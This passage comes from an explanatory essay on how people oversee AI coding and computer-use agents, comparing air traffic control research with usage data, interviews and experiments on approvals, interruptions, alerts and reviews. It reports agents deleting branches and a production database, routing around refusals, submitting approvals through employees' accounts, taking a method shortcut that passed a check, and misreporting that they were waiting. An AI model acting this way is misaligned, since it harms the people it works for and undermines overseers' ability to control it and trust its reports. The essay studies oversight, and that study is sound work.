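In the 2001 to 2004 records, investigators marked the briefing as a cause of 455 errors, but Bailey and colleagues could find details of only 37. Slightly more than half of those 37 happened in the first ten minutes after the incoming controller took over, though this share isn't adjusted for how much working time fell in those minutes. In these early errors, incoming controllers had failed to use something in the briefing almost twice as often as outgoing controllers had left something out. A longer briefing would not have helped with most of them, because the incoming controller already had the information.

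The same may be true of a programmer who returns to an agent and reads an accurate summary of its work. Before approving the next command, they could check their understanding by saying what it should change. If the agent is about to delete branches and the programmer can't say which should remain, they aren't ready to approve the command.

Some handovers happen because a controller needs help, so a colleague takes over part of the work or the sector is split in two. Of 74 errors whose written accounts mentioned the briefing, 13 involved this kind of handover and 61 involved one controller replacing another or combining positions. The controller who needed help often called for it late, when the workload was already rising beyond what they could safely manage, so both controllers had to rush.

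A person called in when an agent is in trouble may face similar pressure, with nobody to explain the situation. At a planned checkpoint, by contrast, the agent can wait while the person catches up. An employer could reduce the pressure by having the agent stop before it asks for help, or ask at the first sign of trouble instead of after several failed attempts.

For someone who has been doing other work, each checkpoint is like a handover. They are probably least effective when they first return, because they lack both the preparation a controller gets and a colleague who knows the plan. This conclusion rests mainly on how hard it is to work out what has been happening, since the corrected error rates from air traffic control don't demonstrate it.

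### How long should a controller stay at a position?

Britain's scheme for controllers' hours has long limited operational duty to two hours at a time, followed by a break of at least half an hour. In the six US centres, controllers' sessions at a position averaged 55 minutes, and only about 3% lasted more than two hours.

The US error records can't show whether two hours is the right limit, because only two of the 290 errors happened after that point, too few to reveal a rise. The records also don't show performance declining steadily before then. The error rate was relatively high between 60 and 70 minutes, and Bailey suggests fatigue as a possible reason but cautions that the data can't establish it. That interval had 26 errors, compared with about 19 at the average rate, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

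By contrast, people watching Mackworth's clock got worse within the first hour. The comparison is loose, because an operational error is much rarer and more serious than a missed signal. Still, the flat error rates suggest that people can stay effective for longer when they direct events as well as watch them. These rates don't justify leaving a programmer to watch an agent for two hours, because a passive watcher lacks the activity that may have kept the controllers engaged.

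Controllers also make errors in quiet periods. Research reviewed by Schroeder and colleagues found that in the late 1970s, US controllers made more of their errors in light and moderate traffic than in heavy traffic. But investigators judged the traffic level subjectively, and the figures don't account for how much time controllers spent at each level. If traffic was heavy a tenth of the time but a fifth of errors happened then, the error rate would still be about twice as high in heavy traffic as at other times. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) treats both too little work and too much as possible sources of error.

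Schroeder's group also describes an analysis of 52 errors that compared traffic in the half hour before and after each one. Traffic had already peaked when the error occurred in 61% of cases and had yet to peak in 30%. Controllers may relax or feel tired after a busy spell, but 52 errors are too few to tell which, and the analysis didn't compare them with busy spells that ended without an error. If programmers react the same way, they may be especially likely to miss a failure just after an agent finishes the difficult part of a task.

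### Stepping in after an error has begun

People can usually still correct a loss of separation. To see how often they contained one, Bailey sorted 1,293 errors from 2001 to 2003 by how much of the required separation remained when the aircraft were closest.

| Required separation remaining | Errors that ended here | Share contained, of all errors that got this far |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 333 | 26% |
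| 75% to 90% | 719 | 75% |
| 34% to 75% | 226 | 94% |
| Less than 34% | 15 | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because no worse category exists. The others suggest that controllers and pilots prevented most errors from becoming serious. But the third band is much wider than the second, which makes containment look easier there. When Bailey used ten equal bands, the share contained fell from 60%, where 70% to 80% of the separation remained, to 44%, where 40% to 50% remained. This may be because some controllers didn't notice the problem until the aircraft were close and had too little time to respond.

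The required separation between aircraft is a safety margin that gives people time to correct a mistake. An agent's commands have no such margin unless somebody adds one. For example, the branch clean-up could move old branches to an archive and delete them a week later. The programmer would then have a week to notice that a colleague's work was missing.

### Do false alerts make controllers ignore true ones?

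Software also warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close, and many of its warnings are false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used the radar tracks surrounding 497 such alerts at five facilities to examine whether false alerts produced a "cry-wolf" effect, in which controllers ignore true alerts or respond to them late.

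Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. The journal version of the study, which covers 495 alerts, gives 45%, with a range of 28% to 58% across facilities. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones, were no slower to respond to them, and had no more losses of separation. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they had evidently noticed the conflict themselves.

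Experiments and experience elsewhere often show the opposite. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned them about other traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots followed the alerts less often and did better at the tracking task. In a report on air traffic control alarms, Ruskin, Rice and Corvin also warn that alarms can make people respond more slowly and less often.

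The controllers probably did better because they could check an alert against what they already knew about the traffic. The student pilots were busy with something else and relied more on the alerts to notice conflicts. Someone who approves an agent's actions at occasional checkpoints is more like the student pilots, unless the approval screen gives them enough information to judge for themselves. Likewise, a false alert may do less harm to a programmer who has followed the agent's work than to one who hasn't looked at it all morning.

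Wickens's result comes from comparing only five facilities, which may have differed in other ways, such as training or traffic, and it covers only a moderate range of false-alert rates. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at US en-route centres were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Wickens's.

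*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports an extreme case from upper airspace in West Africa, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over eleven months to be false. Alerts came only about once a day, far below the alarm limits for industrial plants, but a controller there would see a true one about twice a year. Results from facilities where around half the alerts are true can't show whether people would still take such a rare true alert seriously. An automated monitor looking for rare failures by an AI agent could easily produce a similar share of false alarms.

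### Speed, procedures and a shared picture

Aircraft are easier to supervise than agents, partly because they can't jump from one place to another, so a controller can estimate where each one will be in five minutes. An agent can change a hundred files in a few seconds, and its next action may have little connection with the last. The controllers' ability to notice conflicts minutes ahead is therefore weak evidence that a programmer could foresee an agent's next harmful command.

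Pilots also follow a standard procedure of repeating instructions back, so that the controller can correct a misunderstanding before the aircraft moves. Even so, Schroeder and colleagues found that miscommunication was a leading cause of errors, and that pilots were more likely to repeat an instruction wrongly when it was complex. An agent could likewise restate its task before starting, for instance by saying it will delete old branches both on the programmer's machine and on the server. The programmer could then have corrected the mistake in a few seconds, provided the restatement was short enough to read properly.

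Radar shows everyone in the control room much the same aircraft positions, and an incoming controller can study them before taking over. An agent's supervisor may have only a long log and no display of what has changed, so they would need to do more than watch for longer to become more involved. Making some of the decisions could help, such as choosing which branches to keep, but the pilots who missed conflicts while approving automated actions show that brief approval may be too little involvement. Directing every step would keep the programmer better informed, but it would take up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

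## How do people oversee AI agents in practice?

Claude Code users accept about 93% of the agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's post introducing auto mode. The approval rate alone doesn't show how many approvals were wrong.

Suppose users answer 10,000 prompts, approving 9,300 and refusing 700, and 50 of the proposed actions are failures. The approval rate is 93% whether the users refused all 50 failures or approved them all. Some refusals also don't catch a failure, since people refuse harmless commands when they would rather do the job differently. To estimate the number of wrong approvals, someone would have to sample approved actions and judge each one against what the user wanted.

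By August 2026, users' refusals had fallen from about 7% of prompts to the 3% that Anthropic reported. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions.

Many users had also been turning prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow, for example, any Python program, which lets the agent do almost anything. About 62% of users had either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The approval rate excludes every action that ran without a prompt. If people mostly exempt routine commands, the remaining prompts should cover more doubtful actions, and the approval rate should fall. It rose instead, so a change in the mix of prompts probably doesn't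 fully explain the rise.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

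Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The figures are also consistent with other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent longer jobs, which leave more time to interrupt in each turn. People who disliked the agent and quit after 20 sessions never reached 750, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. The averages also don't show that the people who stopped approving actions are the ones who interrupt.

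Users' reasons for interrupting are a more direct test. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions had little to do with failure. In 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about the requirements. About half the interruptions look like responses to something going wrong, and many of those would not count as catches.

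Most turns are also too short to involve much watching. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and by early January 2026 only one in a thousand ran for more than about 45 minutes. A user who watches a typical turn does so for far less time than Mackworth's volunteers, who watched a clock for two hours.

Inside Anthropic, by contrast, staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that staff paid less attention, because an agent that fails less often needs fewer interventions.

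Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built. It saw some human involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as tasks take more steps, so people seem to be less involved in the work where errors have more time to build up. These figures are uncertain because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic may not see a customer's later review.

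Experienced users seem to replace some approvals with interruptions, but the data don't show how closely they watch in between. Anthropic's later post, *How we contain Claude across products*, is more cautious about this style of supervision. It says users must be technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent goes off track, which becomes harder as commands grow more ambitious and people run several agents at once.

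### What developers say about watching

In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 experienced developers said they rarely watched agents in real time. Most never set out to read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy enough to check at the end. People who give agents longer tasks may behave differently. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025.

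These developers often noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Interrupting an agent can take far more attention than pressing a key. One developer found that new instructions didn't get the agent back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work, and they took shortcuts. Some assumed the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Others skimmed the agent's summary, or trusted it when they didn't know the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Developers taking these shortcuts would miss the branch deletion, because the plan to delete old branches was reasonable and the software's tests could all pass after a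 colleague's branch was deleted.

How closely the developers checked an agent's work depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent run freely on a prototype that nobody would use for long.

A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one way of overseeing an agent.

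| Way of overseeing an agent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping it when necessary | 69.2% |
| Checking the result once it has finished | 52.3% |
| Setting limits beforehand | 50.5% |
| Letting it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Reviewing changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watching which files it reads | 26.2% |

A person can be willing to interrupt an agent without watching it continuously, for example by glancing at the screen twice an hour and stopping the agent if it is stuck. The first row therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier interviews. The survey doesn't show how much time people spent on each activity, but 40.2% let agents run with little monitoring, which suggests that constant watching is far from universal.

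When asked how they handle permission requests, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so respondents may have overstated how careful they are. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

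In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, the overall approval rate is an especially poor guide to how they treat dangerous requests, because it mostly reflects routine ones.

One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the limits they had meant to set. An agent may reasonably look for an allowed way to finish its task after a refusal. But a programmer who refuses a command to delete remote branches probably doesn't want the agent to delete them with a different command. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

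### A correct answer from the wrong method

Software developers at least have tests, which catch some errors automatically. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a correct result is not enough. The laboratory's scientists were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary laboratory analysis acceptably. They ran the agents under set conditions and examined the results and records afterwards, rather than watching continuously.

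In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

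Reviewing the agents' method can take much longer than checking their answer. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents identified the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them, which is probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

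Ryo, the laboratory's lead researcher on the project, showed Passi and Singh a quicker check that takes seconds. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a graph of their positions should show one line rising as the other falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step has gone wrong. This resembles the way nuclear operators pick out a few informative readings.

But a good-looking graph can hide other errors. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that passes data between these programming languages without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame, so that each describes the wrong moment. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible, so a researcher would have to know about this danger and check for it separately.

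This evidence comes from one laboratory and a few cases, so it can't show how often agents make such errors. Passi also co-wrote the earlier interview study, so the doubts about live monitoring in the two papers are less independent than they might seem. The fly case is still a clear example of a failure that someone checking only the result would miss.

### When products stop for the user

Products differ in when they require a person to decide. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent (as quoted by Passi and Singh), and the comparison of approval systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). All the products except ChatGPT agent are mainly for coding. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach.

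| Product or mode | When a person has to decide |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, restricted mode | Before every action |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Before most file edits, shell commands and network access |
| Codex | When the agent wants to go beyond its sandbox |
| Devin | Once for the plan, and again for the finished code changes |
| Cursor | As administrators decide, with levels that range from allowing an action to refusing it |
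| ChatGPT agent | Before "actions of consequence" |

Each of these rules would treat the branch clean-up differently. If a sandbox blocks network access, the agent can delete local branches freely but has to ask before it contacts the server, where the programmer most needs to look. A programmer who approves the plan and then the finished code might miss the deletion, because deleting a branch doesn't change the code they review. A rule about consequential actions would cover the deletion only if the product classified it as consequential.

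OpenAI's Operator uses the watch mode described earlier only on sensitive sites. This should keep each period of watching short, but the user still has to notice a bad action in time.

Sandboxes reduce the number of permission requests. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. At that rate, the sixty requests in the branch-cleaning example would fall to about ten. The agent can still damage files inside the sandbox, so the programmer also needs version control or backups.

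Oversight also depends on users' technical knowledge. Anthropic reasons that a typical Claude Code user can read a shell command and judge its risk, while someone using Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, often can't. It therefore built Cowork around a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has selected and any services they connect. This protects people who would otherwise approve commands they don't understand. But the virtual machine also kept out the software companies use to monitor employees' computers, so administrators had to retrieve activity logs afterwards.

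An agent can also hand a decision to the user when no rule requires it to. In the February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. These pauses can help when the agent is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong, as it presumably was when it deleted the remote branches.

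According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval if its reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person therefore steps in late, when the agent is already stuck.

Even a mandatory approval doesn't prove that a person looked at the work. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where coding agents worked through employees' accounts. A colleague's account had to approve code before it could join the protected main version. On 71 occasions, an agent submitted that approval, and the platform recorded it just as it would have recorded a person's. A person may have made the decision and told the agent to submit it, but the company kept no record of who decided.

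### Three failures and the time available to stop them

A gate offered the best protection against the branch deletion, because a watcher would probably have had only a few seconds' warning. A reviewer could still have repaired the damage the next day if a colleague had a copy of the branches and nobody had needed them in the meantime.

Anthropic's incident log also includes an agent attempting migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a production database. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit erased a production database. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* cites this incident as one reason for human oversight. With a live database, even a short delay can harm customers, and a watcher would probably react too late. Someone who reviews the agent's work later can restore the last backup, but anything entered since then is lost. A gate works much better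 for this kind of failure, and keeping the database password away from the agent is better still, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

In the fly analysis, by contrast, a gate would probably have failed because running the analysis program was harmless and the mistake was in its method. A watcher could have caught the mistake by reading the program as the agent wrote it, but would have had to keep up with the agent while thinking about the biology. A review afterwards did catch it, and the delay did no harm because nobody had yet relied on the result. The review would have come too late if the laboratory had already published it.

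As in the fly analysis, many failures leave plenty of time to step in. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before an error showed in the outcome was 67% of the run's length. In a one-hour run, that would mean an error at about eleven minutes that showed in the outcome about forty minutes later.

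In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply. For 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes. A person who checked in after five minutes could have seen the problem and saved the remaining 17 minutes without watching continuously. Preventing the renaming would have required a gate before that action.

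In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error. Returning the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the others, the mistake was often in the plan, so the agent would have repeated it.

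These findings favour occasional review, but they may make it look too easy. An AI model identified the errors after reading complete records of runs known to have failed. A person checking halfway through wouldn't know whether anything was wrong. Successful runs may also contain many harmless contradictions, but the study didn't examine those runs, so it can't show how many false alarms a reviewer would raise.

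### Where the checking goes

When people stop watching an agent's steps, they still have to check its work in other ways. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call this the reduced-supervision paradox in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. Before the task, somebody has to decide what the agent may do. During the task, the system has to keep records and let someone stop the agent. Afterwards, somebody has to check the result, repair any damage and deal with complaints.

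The developers in the interviews show this shift. They spent little time watching agents work, but they wrote instructions, negotiated plans and reviewed code, and one complained of having to review everything again each time the agent fixed something. If an agent works alone for three hours and a programmer then spends forty minutes reading its changes, those forty minutes should count as human attention. Leaving them out would make unattended agents seem to need much less human attention than they do.

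Shi and DiFranzo point out two dangers in moving oversight to the end. A short summary can hide the step where the important decision happened, and the agent that did the work may also write the explanation and run the checks meant to justify it. Both dangers apply to the shortcuts that developers described, such as trusting a summary or accepting tests the agent wrote itself.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents to see what agents offer in place of step-by-step supervision. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The documents covered agents' capabilities far better than the ways people can stop or correct them.

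| Feature | Documents that clearly describe it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records of its activity | 37 |
| Where checkpoints occur | 6 |
| Checking by something independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery from a mistake | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

The researchers chose documents that were rich in technical detail, so the counts aren't representative, and companies may have safeguards that they don't describe publicly. But the pattern still matters to anyone choosing an agent, because a complete log is useful evidence after a failure but can't prevent one, and someone has to find the time to read it. The person harmed may not have access to the log. For example, a colleague whose branch is deleted needs to know which agent deleted it, on whose authority, and whom to ask to restore it.

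Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Article requires oversight measures that suit the system's risk, autonomy and use, without specifying checkpoints or continuous monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* expects tension between these requirements and the time-saving shortcuts that developers use. Most coding agents are unlikely to count as high-risk, although an agent that screens job applicants could. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December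 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

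## What happens when ways of overseeing AI agents are tested in experiments?

Usage records and interviews can't show which way of overseeing an agent works best, because people decide how closely to supervise each job and may watch most closely when they already expect trouble. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the form of oversight.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of the different ways of overseeing agents. It compared four strategies in a study of 48 people supervising computer-use agents, which operate websites and programs by clicking and typing, much as a person would. The agents worked in a live web environment, so people had to respond while the agents were running.

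### Four strategies and two outcomes

Chen and colleagues distinguish strategies by how the person and the agent divide the work and how much the person takes part during it. Their risk-gated strategy is a form of checkpoint approval, and their per-action confirmation is the same as per-action approval. In supervised co-execution, the person and the agent work from a plan, and the person follows the agent's progress and can step in. The remaining strategy is a structured mix, which might combine a plan at the start with stops at risky points.

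Supervised co-execution is the closest of the four to continuous monitoring. But it also gives the person a plan, so any advantage over risk gating could come from the plan, the monitoring or both.

The researchers measured how often the agent did something problematic and how often people corrected such an action once it was visible. The choice of strategy affected how often problems occurred more reliably than how often people corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at stepping in did not improve as much.

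It is hard to compare how well people intervene under different oversight strategies, because each strategy leaves them different problems to catch. Suppose an agent without a plan takes 40 problematic actions over 100 hotel bookings, 20 obvious and 20 subtle. People stop 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, which is 50% overall. If a plan then prevents 15 of the obvious problems and 5 of the subtle ones, people with the same skill stop only 35% of those that remain.

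| | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious problems | 20 | 5 |
| Subtle problems | 20 | 15 |
| Problems the person stops | 20 | 7 |
| Share stopped | 50% | 35% |
| Problems let through | 20 | 13 |

People with a plan look worse at intervening, although they are equally skilled and let fewer problems through. A plan that mostly prevented subtle problems would instead make people look better than they are. The share of problems stopped is also less certain when there are fewer problems. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by planting the same problematic actions under every strategy, but they would then miss the problems that a plan prevents. Catches per hour would also be misleading here, because they would fall by almost two-thirds for the same hours of attention.

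Participants' accounts suggest that whether they stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement. Participants rated no strategy best on every measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and these varied with the context.

### When people can edit the plan

Correcting an agent's plan before it starts work could prevent problems. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people online. The agent used GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. It drafted plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights, then carried them out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some neither.

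Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, which the researchers scored from 1 to 5. On average, people made all three correct plans and one of the flawed ones worse. A plan that already scores 5 can only go down, so some decline was almost inevitable. The plans also had to follow a strict format, and some of the decline may reflect trouble with the format rather than poor judgement about the task. But the researchers excluded four people who had produced mostly low-quality plans, so the averages may understate the harm.

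Editing did improve results for one flawed plan. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, but the agent had put both transactions into one step. It could take only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. An edit could fix this flaw, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result, compared with none of those who had to accept it as written.

Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct outcome. Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate.

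Letting people approve or correct each action significantly improved the results of only one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, the share with a correct result rose from 6% to 23% when they had this control over actions.

Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct when people had no involvement and 56% when they could both edit the plan and approve each action. This difference could easily be due to chance. The more involved participants also reported a higher mental load, and the researchers paid them for ten extra minutes because the study took them longer.

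These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies. But every agent in He and colleagues' earlier experiment had a plan, so the experiment tested the value of letting people edit a plan rather than of having one. A plan might help mainly by keeping the agent on course, even if the person never improves it. Newer agents may also write better plans and follow them more closely.

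### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are tricks that websites use to steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as ticking a consent box in advance or hiding a charge. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern on each. Their 22 participants did eight tasks by themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The participants supervised recordings of Operator so that its behaviour was the same for everyone, and they could pause or skip a recording to show that they disagreed.

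The researchers write that people were less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks when supervising, but their detailed results show an improvement in only ten. People avoided the trick less often when supervising in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided it under both arrangements.

Much of the improvement may also have come from the agent. In separate tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the tricks and paused to ask for confirmation at the other five. Between 91% and 100% of supervisors avoided each of those 11. The five where Operator paused are a better test of what supervisors add.

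| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Supervisors avoided these five tricks 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. That is a substantial gain if it holds up, but each figure comes from only about eleven people. Supervisors still fell for the tricks nearly half the time, even though the agent had stopped to ask. Several participants accepted having to register as normal because other websites had required it.

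People often avoided a trick without recognising it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a sensible precaution, but the experiment included no harmless websites, so stopping a task never counted as a false alarm. Someone who stopped nearly every task would have scored well while getting little use from the agent.

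Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. The gap is small, but the interviews support it. Several people had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Trying to work out what the agent was doing left people less attention for judging whether it should be doing it. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, often missing actions, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

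### Checking code that looks finished

Programmers can miss errors in an agent's work even when they have much more time to inspect it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, it made an error that caused an automated check to fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it made a silent defect, an error that the check didn't detect. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

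People readily identified the visible failures, but they resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Carelessness explains few of the misses, because people nearly always did some checking of their own. The researchers traced how far each check got.

| What the person did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
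|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects without a targeted test of this kind. The biggest drop is from tasks where people checked something to tasks where they checked something relevant. In 23 tasks, people only reran an existing example or asked the agent in general terms to check its code.

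In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero. To design a useful check of this kind, a person guesses what might be wrong and then looks for a result that would expose it.

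Even the right evidence wasn't always enough. In five tasks, people produced a result that exposed the defect and didn't realise what it meant.

Activity was a poor sign of effective checking. People who resolved a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They also spent longer on the task, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the figures don't prove that the others would have done better by looking longer. An employer who judged reviewers by how many tests they ran or how busy they looked could easily reward the less effective ones.

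Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who regularly handed long tasks to AI did no better than people who didn't.

After seeing their results on the first three tasks, participants resolved 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28%. They did extra checks as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant and participants interpreted them better. The feedback may have taught them to look for hidden traps, though they had also had more practice. They remained highly confident in the code they got wrong.

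A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the 11 cases came from only six people. Detection rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

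### Reviewing the agent's record

An agent's record might help people find such errors if it were easier to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of twelve people each, all of whom worked at a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that lets people supervise an agent as it browses the web and runs code. Its record lists the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots.

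In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the ordinary record. Adding a pizza to an online order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, while working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of those attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

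The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement and what the agent had assumed.

| Summary | Wrong answers spotted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 294 seconds |
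| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake by showing a sensible sequence of steps but not the error in one of them. People were most accurate with the checklist, but it took them so long that they spotted more wrong answers per hour with the linked text (about 6.4, compared with 4.3). Both rankings are uncertain because each design had its own set of tasks and people were thinking aloud as they worked.

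For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's full record. Twelve new participants each reviewed four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

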